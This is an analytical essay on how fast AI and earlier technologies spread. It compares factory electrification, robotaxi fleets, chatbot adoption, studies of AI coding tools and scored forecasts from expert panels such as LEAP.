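In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that ran along the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. Manufacturers moved away from this system in three stages:

1. They replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts.
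2. They divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft.
3. They gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts altogether.

Savings on energy were never going to justify much expense. Moving to the second stage typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so the most a factory could expect to save was

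25% × 3% = 0.75%

of its costs. The third stage was worth far more. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes under a clear ceiling, and in 1901 some of them reported 20% to 30% more output from the same space, machines and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineers' meetings, so they probably exaggerate the typical gain.

The third stage also required the most complementary investment. A factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign their products, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range. Factories also needed cheap electricity. In 1909, they still generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 utilities powered most of it.

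*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) argues that factory electrification started slowly mainly because replacing serviceable old factories didn't pay. One shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

Engineers at the time made the same mistake as many AI forecasters: they were right about where factories were heading but expected the change too soon. In 1904 one engineer was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. He was about two decades too early. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending, for many uses, that a group of machines share one motor.

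Productivity followed a similar course. David and Wright report that American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to labour and capital for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. The improvement reached 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. But the end of mass immigration had also made labour much more expensive, so employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. David and Wright credit both electric motors and these labour changes, so the 1920s boom doesn't measure the effect of motors alone.

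### Unmeasured investment

Some complementary investment never appears in the accounts. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that official statistics therefore understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it later. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the process. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians don't count the new process as output. If the 100 workers then make 115 units a year, measured productivity rises by 28%, although part of that is the return on the earlier work. After adjusting for the uncounted investment that goes with computer hardware and software, the paper puts the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official figure. A 2018 version found that the effect of AI was still small but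 growing.

The theory gives a good reason not to dismiss AI just because productivity statistics are disappointing. It is less useful for forecasting, since a firm that wasted its money on reorganisation would show the same early fall in productivity as one that invested well. Only the later rise distinguishes the two firms, and it may take years to appear.

### The 2024 study of computer vision

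A study of computer vision, meaning software that interprets images, put figures on the gap between what AI can do and what is worth automating. Earlier research had measured how many tasks were "exposed" to AI, without asking whether anyone would pay to automate them. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, took three steps:

1. They surveyed workers to find out how well a system would have to perform each task.
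2. They worked out what kind of system could perform that well.
3. They compared the cost of building and running it with the wages it would save.

The Decoder's *Visual AI may change the job market slower than expected* reports that 36% of American jobs outside farming had at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% had one that was worth automating. MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact* gives the result in terms of pay: automation made economic sense for about 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks. Those tasks accounted for only 1.6% of employees' pay, so the share worth automating was

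23% × 1.6% = 0.4%.

Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that even if costs fell by 20% a year, computer vision would take decades to become worthwhile for firms across these tasks. At that rate, costs fall a hundredfold in about 21 years. But a supplier that built one system for 100 customers and split the development cost among them would cut each customer's share a hundredfold immediately. The researchers acknowledged that adoption could be faster if companies sold AI as a service.

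That has since happened. Companies now sell access to general models that can interpret images, so a firm with a simple visual task may not need to build a system. The 23% figure reflects costs at the time, so it is a poor guide to 2026. But other costs remain. A bakery that wants software to spot burnt loaves still has to install cameras, connect them to the production line and decide who deals with mistakes.

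The study also treated automation as a yes-or-no decision. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets firms choose how accurate a system to use, so they can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. This is closer to how companies use agents, and it allows adoption to begin well before full automation is profitable.

### What one more customer requires

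The amount of new equipment each customer needs helps to explain why chatbots have grown so much faster than robotaxis.

| | One more robotaxi in service | One more chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| Device | A car with sensors, which the operator usually buys | A phone or computer the user already owns |
| Other equipment | Depot space and charging near the riders | Computing capacity, which can be far away |
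| Local preparation | Mapping and testing in each new area | Usually none |
| Daily labour | Cleaning, charging, repairs and remote help | Very little |
| Use elsewhere | Only after someone moves the car | The same computers can serve another city or country |

Brooks notes that software is almost free to copy "if the machines already exist", as they did for chatbots. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) partly attributes AI's rapid adoption to this existing equipment and to people being able to use AI by typing or speaking, without training. In 2025, 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. The internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two, and personal computers took 20 years to reach most American homes. These differences fit the explanation, since early computer buyers had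 to pay for the machine, early internet users needed a connection, and most chatbot users already had both.

ChatGPT's million users in its first five days show how large the difference is. To give a million people one ride each in the same time, at Waymo's recent rate of 18 trips per car per day, a robotaxi company would need

1,000,000 ÷ (18 × 5) = 11,100 cars,

nearly three times Waymo's current fleet.

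Waymo doesn't seem to expect many more rides from each car. Its targets for the end of 2026, 8,000 cars and a million rides a week, work out to 125 rides per car per week, about what it already achieves. To double its rides, it has to double its cars and find somewhere to park, charge and clean them. Brooks complains that people assume supply chains and customer support will simply appear. On a recent Waymo trip, he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with support staff and was then dropped somewhere other than his house.

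Chatbots need physical investment too. But when Anthropic ran short of computing capacity, it could rent more from a competitor and use it to serve customers anywhere. Waymo can't meet a sudden rise in demand in Phoenix with another company's taxis. Computing capacity is also easier to reassign from one product to another.

Tesla is a good test of the hardware explanation because its customers had already bought the cars. Musk's 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis relied on turning customers' cars into taxis with new software. Tesla has only about 1,300 robotaxis, and owners still can't add their own, though the service could have spread almost as fast as an app if vehicles were the only constraint. The software wasn't reliable enough to run without supervision, so the need for equipment can't explain Tesla's late start. That need better explains Waymo's slow growth after 2020, although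 Waymo's Californian cars now drive a large share of their miles empty, which suggests that vehicles aren't its only constraint.

### More code at one company

Software can reach its users quickly and still take a long time to change how they work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

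The company met its target in the tenth month. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement made little difference. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, then kept rising with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. However, productive developers may simply have used AI more.

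AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but these estimates were too uncertain to rule out no gain. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

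Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could have been chance. Like owners of old factories, developers of older code had to work around decisions made for earlier technology. The newer code was also in more modern languages, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. The result is consistent with METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down on large, long-established projects.

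Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether the code will be harder to maintain.

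The company's spending rose much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20 times, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The cost of the tool per pull request therefore rose by a factor of

20 ÷ 1.7 = 12.

At about $19 per pull request, the AI still cost little compared with an engineer's time. A forecaster who correctly predicted this company's output could still have badly underestimated what it would pay Anthropic. Similar behaviour at other companies would help explain why AI revenue beat forecasts while the effect on finished work remained modest.

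The company was an unusually favourable place to introduce AI because it encouraged experiments and put no limit on how much AI its developers used. Most firms would probably have taken longer. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI's benefits are generally smaller in field experiments (15%–30%) than in controlled trials (20%–60%). It also reports that traditional companies often change their organisation very little.

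### From code to finished software

A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tracked the gains from writing code through to releasing software among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each AI user with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

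| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 180% includes work by autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. With agents that work alongside a programmer, commits rose by 109% and releases by 20%.

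Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which AI's output and human work are poor substitutes for each other. Let X be the amount of code and H the amount of human work needed to turn it into a product. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25. If both matter equally at the start, finished output is then

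Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When code (X) and human work (H) are both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code alone raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount raises it only to 1.26, because people still have to review, test and release the code. The equal weights on X and H are illustrative, but any low elasticity of substitution between them would also limit output.

New apps also have to find users. The number of new apps in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store has risen sharply since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, which doesn't need to attract customers and may bring larger benefits.

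The two studies reach different conclusions about why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early adopters of Claude Code rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and they conclude that better models matter more than practice. In the other study, He and colleagues found that gains grew with accumulated use, and that AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after any new model. Neither result is decisive, because Demirer and colleagues had only about four weeks of data after the release, and He and colleagues had few non-users left to compare with. The method He and colleagues used also couldn't detect an improvement that reached everyone at once, for instance through automated review.

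If practice drives the gains, companies that start late will have to spend months catching up. If better models drive them, every user may improve as soon as a new model arrives, with little extra investment.

### Slow and fast diffusion

Brooks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people and organisations adapt much more slowly than AI methods improve, so the largest effects will take decades. Brooks allows 20 years or more for software, and *Deployment at scale takes decades* gives an example from his own research. In 1985 he and a French team independently published a way for robots to map their surroundings, but the technique took about 30 years to start becoming practical. Cheap chips, whose development owed much to demand from deep learning, later made it practical on a large scale.

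You and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, raise the possibility that each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption. A single wave usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Suppose chatbots could earn at most $20 billion a year and already earn $18 billion, so their revenue can grow by only another 11%. If coding agents then open a new market worth $200 billion, rapid growth can begin again, and a forecast that predicted a slowdown from the first curve will be far too low. You and Bye treat this as an open question, and think 2026 could equally be the last great spurt of growth.

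Each argument has implications for 2026, although neither side published these as forecasts.

| | Slow diffusion | A new wave with each capability step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of coding agents | Low, since most were about a year old | A rapid rise as models improved | 22%–29% of GitHub projects by February |
| AI companies' revenue | Slower growth as early users signed up | A burst after coding agents improved | OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate up 3.5 times by August |
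| Finished software | A small increase | A larger increase, if each wave also changed how people work | Releases up 30% among AI users, on data to December 2025 |
| The wider economy | Little change | Little change yet | The two companies' revenue was about a thousandth of the world economy |

*Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 projects and found them in roughly a quarter by February 2026. The first such tool appeared in 2024, and nearly all the large AI companies released one in spring 2025. This is much faster adoption than a 20-year timetable would suggest. But a project counts even if its developers still plan, review and release software as they did before, so the figure is better evidence of adoption than of integration.

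The slow view was therefore too pessimistic about adoption and spending, but it has been more accurate about finished software. The idea of successive waves fits the revenue figures better, but it is easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any burst of growth will come shortly after some new model's release. A fair test would be to name the next step in advance. You and Bye suggest it could be agents that can carry out large projects, or agents that automate office work well beyond coding.

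Surveys of AI researchers weakly support a long delay between capability and deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A survey a year earlier put full automation at 2164, and an estimate that moves by 48 years in one year is a poor guide to how long diffusion will take.

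AI could also shorten the delay because, unlike the electric motor, it can do some of the work of reorganising a company to use it. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might take over the role skilled workers once played in working out how to use new technology. Automated code review is an early example, because AI did some of the reviewing after AI-written code had made reviewers scarce.

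AI can't yet do all the complementary work that deployment requires. Appel and colleagues found that complex tasks depend on giving a model the right background information, which a company may have scattered across old systems or never written down. Collecting it could require expensive changes to the company's data and organisation. If agents learn to do this work too, software releases should begin to catch up with code commits, and forecasts based on how the electric motor spread will predict adoption that is too slow.

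## Cases that break the pattern

Most of the evidence so far fits the rule that forecasters expect too much of machines that move, such as cars and robots, and too little of software. But some software has fallen far short of forecasts, and some forecasts about driverless cars were too cautious. These exceptions help to show whether the rule depends on software itself or on features it often has, such as mistakes that do little harm and output that is easy to check.

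### Software that fell short

Hinton's forecast about radiology is the clearest exception. Hospitals already had scanners and computers, so a new model needed little new equipment. The longer of his two deadlines, ten years, passed in 2026, and AI still reads only some kinds of scan well.

IBM's Watson, the computer system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, also disappointed in medicine. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2014 that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, hoped Watson would earn $10 billion a year within ten years. In cancer care, one of Watson's most prominent uses, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a Watson project, according to a University of Texas audit, and shelved it without using it to treat patients. IBM never published Watson's revenue, so nobody can calculate the exact error. In 2022, IBM sold the data and software of its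 health business for a reported price of around $1 billion, about a tenth of what Rometty had hoped all of Watson would earn each year.

Both cases fit the reliability explanation better than the physical-digital rule. A wrong diagnosis or treatment can kill, and a doctor can often check the machine's advice only by working through the case again, which takes nearly as much effort as doing the work without the machine.

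During the chatbot wave of 2016, the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse. This forecast is harder to score because nobody counted the conversations, but it was probably far too high.

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". According to Epoch AI, agents' scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, nearly tripled during 2025. But in October the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. Pan and colleagues also found that people still intervened often in the work of most deployed agents.

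Altman was more accurate about programming, where coding agents spread quickly. Outside programming, his forecast looks at least a year early, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index did not reach 41.3% until November 2026. The forecast can't be scored exactly because he wrote "may" and never said how large a change would be material.

### Physical forecasts that were too low

Waymo's fleet has beaten one of its targets. The company planned in 2025 to grow from 1,500 cars to 3,500 by the end of 2026, according to a forecaster quoted in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It had 4,000 by October 2026, a ratio of at least

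4,000 ÷ 3,500 = 1.14.

Brooks made a much larger error in the same direction about driverless taxis that let passengers choose their own pick-up points. His date of 2032 was about seven and a half years too late.

### Ten cases and six explanations

The table compares ten forecasts, each with a date and an outcome, against six of the proposed explanations. The first five forecasts were too high or too early, and the last five were too low or too late.

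| Forecast | Error | Cost of an uncaught mistake | Checking | Permission needed | Organised resistance | New equipment per customer | Made by the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years | About 5 years early | High | Hard | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Aurora, 2021: driverless freight in late 2023 | 16 months early | High | Hard | Little in Texas | Little in Texas | Yes | Yes |
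| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists by 2026 at the latest | Early; still true only of some scans | High | Hard | Yes | No | Little | No |
| OpenAI: a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 | Up to 7 months early | Usually low | Varies | No | No | Little | Yes |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code by September | Too high | Usually low | Varies | No | Little | Little | Yes |
| OpenAI staff, 2022: at most 100,000 ChatGPT users in a week | Ratio at least 10 | Usually low | Varies | No | No | Little | Yes |
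| AI Digest survey: $16 billion of AI revenue at the end of 2025 | Ratio 1.9 | Usually low | Varies | No | Little | Little | No |
| Anthropic, 2025: $20 billion run rate at the end of 2026 | Ratio at least 4.1 | Usually low | Varies | No | Little | Little | Yes |
| Brooks, 2018: no free choice of pick-up points before 2032 | 7.5 years late | High | Hard | Yes | Some | Yes | No |
| Waymo, 2025: 3,500 cars by the end of 2026 | Ratio at least 1.14 | High | Hard | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |

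None of the six columns cleanly separates the forecasts that were too high from those that were too low. The consequences of an uncaught mistake come closest. In all three cases where the outcome was nearly double the forecast or more, the product's mistakes usually had minor consequences. Ease of checking tracks the forecast error about as well, but it varies so closely with the consequences of mistakes that it's impossible to tell from these ten cases which matters more.

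The need for new equipment helps explain why robotaxi fleets grow slowly, but it doesn't explain Hinton's error or Amodei's, and two of the five forecasts that were too low were about cars. The need for permission is no better at predicting whether a forecast will be too high or too low. Aurora needed no state permit in Texas and was still late. But permission can determine whether a single forecast comes true. Murphy and colleagues note that Waymo planned in 2025 to expand to Washington DC in 2026. The bill that would have allowed robotaxis there stalled in November, so Waymo will almost certainly miss that date however good its cars are.

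Organised resistance is also a poor guide to whether a forecast will be too high or too low. Robotaxis met some resistance in both kinds of case, and the other products met little. Knowing that a vendor made the forecast doesn't help much either, since vendors made four of the five forecasts that were too high and three of the five that were too low.

### Opposite errors about the same product

The table includes three pairs of forecasts in which a company, or someone in it, was too optimistic once and too cautious another time:

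- Waymo's fleet plan was far too large in 2018 and slightly too small in 2025.
- OpenAI's staff expected too few people to use ChatGPT in its first week, and the company later expected a billion weekly users too soon.
- Amodei overestimated how much code AI would write by September 2025. A month after that deadline, Anthropic's revenue target for 2026, which depended heavily on coding tools, was far too low.

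The nature of the product can't explain these reversals, because it barely changed within each pair. An error depends on both the forecast and the outcome. Expensive equipment may slow a fleet's growth, but a forecaster who allows for that can still be right, and one who overestimates the effect will forecast too little growth.

The direction of a forecast's error also depends on what it measures. For AI to write 90% of code, nearly every programmer has to use it heavily, and the share cannot exceed 100%. But revenue can grow rapidly even if only a minority of customers spend much more. Amodei's forecast and Anthropic's target could therefore miss in opposite directions, even though both depended on the same tools.

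### How little ten cases can show

The ten forecasts cover only three technologies: self-driving vehicles, medical imaging and large language models. Forecasts about the same technology are not independent, because one surprise can make all of them wrong.

With so few independent cases, an explanation can easily fit by chance. Suppose forecasters made one kind of error about each of three technologies, and a column of yes-or-no answers has nothing to do with those errors. If yes and no are equally likely, the column will still line up perfectly, in one direction or the other, with a probability of

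2 ÷ 2³ = 1/4.

If there are six such columns and they are independent of one another, the chance that at least one lines up perfectly is

1 − (3/4)⁶ = 82%.

With ten independent technologies, it would be about 1%.

The causes also tend to occur together. A driverless taxi can kill someone, needs permits in many places, costs a lot to build and threatens drivers' jobs, so its slow spread is evidence for all four explanations. Driverless trucks in Texas and medical software are more informative because each has some of these features without the others.

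In these ten cases, whether a product was already in public use predicts the direction of the forecast's error little better than a coin toss. Waymo's two plans suggested, after the results were known, that forecasts might be too high before public use and too low afterwards. This explanation fits both Waymo plans, Aurora, Hinton, the AI Digest survey and Anthropic's target, but not ChatGPT's first week, OpenAI's billion users, Amodei's forecast or Brooks's. The six cases it fits include the two that suggested it.

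### Remembering the bold failures

People are much more likely to remember a chief executive who promised a million robotaxis and delivered none than an analyst whose modest sales forecast was too low. Suppose that out of 100 wrong forecasts, 50 were too high and 50 were too low. If people remember 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will remember 20 that were too high and 5 that were too low. Four-fifths of the errors they remember will then be over-predictions, although the true share is half.

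These memories can influence new forecasts. One person quoted by Murphy and colleagues predicted slow growth for driverless cars because they had always seemed "much closer than in actuality". Another, who doubted that investment in AI would keep growing, called Amodei's forecast about code "a fantastic dud". Both described real failures, but a list of failures doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

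The remedy is to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and then score all of them. The AI Digest survey did this for 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute did it in its 2022 tournament. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Digest survey's organisers have repeated it with new questions on revenue and public opinion, so it will soon be possible to see whether people corrected their errors. But neither the survey nor the tournament asked much about the physical deployment of AI.

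### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a broader project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. The institute regularly surveys 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. It asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

Events have already settled or nearly overtaken several of the experts' forecasts about what AI can do.

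| Question | Median expert forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| Best score on the hard programming problems of LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
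| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030 | 20% chance | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026 |

The FrontierMath error was modest. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, so the result fell just inside the range they thought likely. The programming result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* looks more dramatic, since AI reached in weeks a score that experts had expected to take five years. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. AI came within 20 minutes of the task-length forecast in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) with more than seven months left.

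The mathematics question shows why the exact rules matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* says that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030. The November proof is too late for 2027 but could still count for 2030.

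### Robotaxis in 2027 and 2030

The panel's best test of physical deployment asks how large a share of American ride-hailing trips driverless vehicles at SAE Level 4 or higher will provide in 2027 and 2030. Level 4 allows remote advice, so Waymo's rides count. Murphy and colleagues estimate that Americans took 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day in 2024. If the total hasn't changed, Waymo's share in November 2026 was about

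71,000 ÷ 13,600,000 = 0.5%.

The table shows how many cars each group's median forecast would require if every car made 18 trips a day, about what Waymo's cars average now.

| Group | Share in 2027 | Cars needed | Share in 2030 | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 53,000 | 20% | 151,000 |
| Public | 5% | 38,000 | 12% | 91,000 |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 15,000 | 8% | 60,000 |

Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If it succeeds and each car still makes 18 trips a day, its share will be

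20,000 × 18 ÷ 13,600,000 = 2.6%.

The superforecasters would then be nearly right, and the experts would be right only if other companies ran more than 30,000 driverless taxis. Tesla, the second-largest operator, has about 1,300.

Waymo's recent growth suggests an even lower figure. Its weekly rides took about 19 months to double, from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 in November 2026. If they keep doubling at that rate, Waymo's share will be about 0.9% at the end of 2027 and 3% at the end of 2030. All three groups' forecasts will then have been too high, unless Waymo's competitors grow much faster.

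Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He started from an estimate of 0.27% for late 2024 and assumed that the share would double every year, which gives

0.27% × 2³ = 2.2% and 0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.3%.

He thought the experts had paid too little attention to regulation and the work of expanding from city to city, so he was more cautious than they were about 2027. For 2030, his doubling rule gives more than twice the median superforecaster's figure, so a small error in the growth rate matters much more over the longer period.

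The question's phrase "in 2027" could mean the average over the whole year or the rate at the end of it. If the share doubles steadily over the year, the average is about 28% below the final rate. That difference could decide whether a forecast of 2% looks slightly too high or slightly too low.

### Forecasts that could separate the explanations

So far, the panel's expert forecasts have been too low for software and look too high for cars, as the simple rule predicts. But the software questions that have resolved are about capability, while the car question is about deployment. The results could be explained equally well by experts underestimating what AI can do and overestimating how soon people will use it.

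A forecast about office software could help tell these two rules apart. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 4% of American working hours at the end of 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The distinction between physical and digital products will look more useful if the true figures are much higher, and the distinction between capability and deployment will look more useful if they are lower.

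This question probably started from too low a figure, as the AI Digest survey's revenue question did. Murphy and colleagues told respondents that AI assisted 2% of working hours in 2024, the midpoint of a published estimate. A later revision of that estimate raised the midpoint to 4.1%. The experts' forecast for the end of 2025 was therefore no higher than the revised figure for 2024. If the 2027 result is well above 8%, part of the error will come from the starting figure.

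Robots offer another test. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus give a 74% chance that someone will sell a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video for under $20,000 before 2030. That could happen without many homes buying one. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers what would happen if robots could do most manual work. Demand might be nearly unlimited, but factories would still have to make each robot. If capable robots go on sale and then spread slowly, the need for new equipment will explain the delay better than it explains the slow spread of today's household robots, which can't yet do the work.

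Industrial robots are a useful comparison because they are an established product. Deloitte predicted that the number installed worldwide would pass 5 million in 2025 and could reach 5.5 million in 2026. If forecasts like this prove accurate, needing to install new equipment does not by itself make deployment hard to predict.

At the end of 2030, LEAP's experts will also vote on whether each of nine possible barriers slowed AI adoption compared with popular expectations in 2025. The median expert predicts that 40% of the panel will blame unreliable systems and 40% will blame the difficulty of integrating AI into organisations. The median forecasts are between 30% and 35% for regulation, cultural resistance and poor data, and between 20% and 25% for cost, a lack of uses, a lack of skills and a wider social backlash.

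The panel fixed the list in 2025, so nobody can add a convenient explanation in 2030. But the vote will record what experts believe about the causes, and "popular expectations" is so vague that two experts could agree on how far AI has spread and still disagree on whether anything slowed it down.
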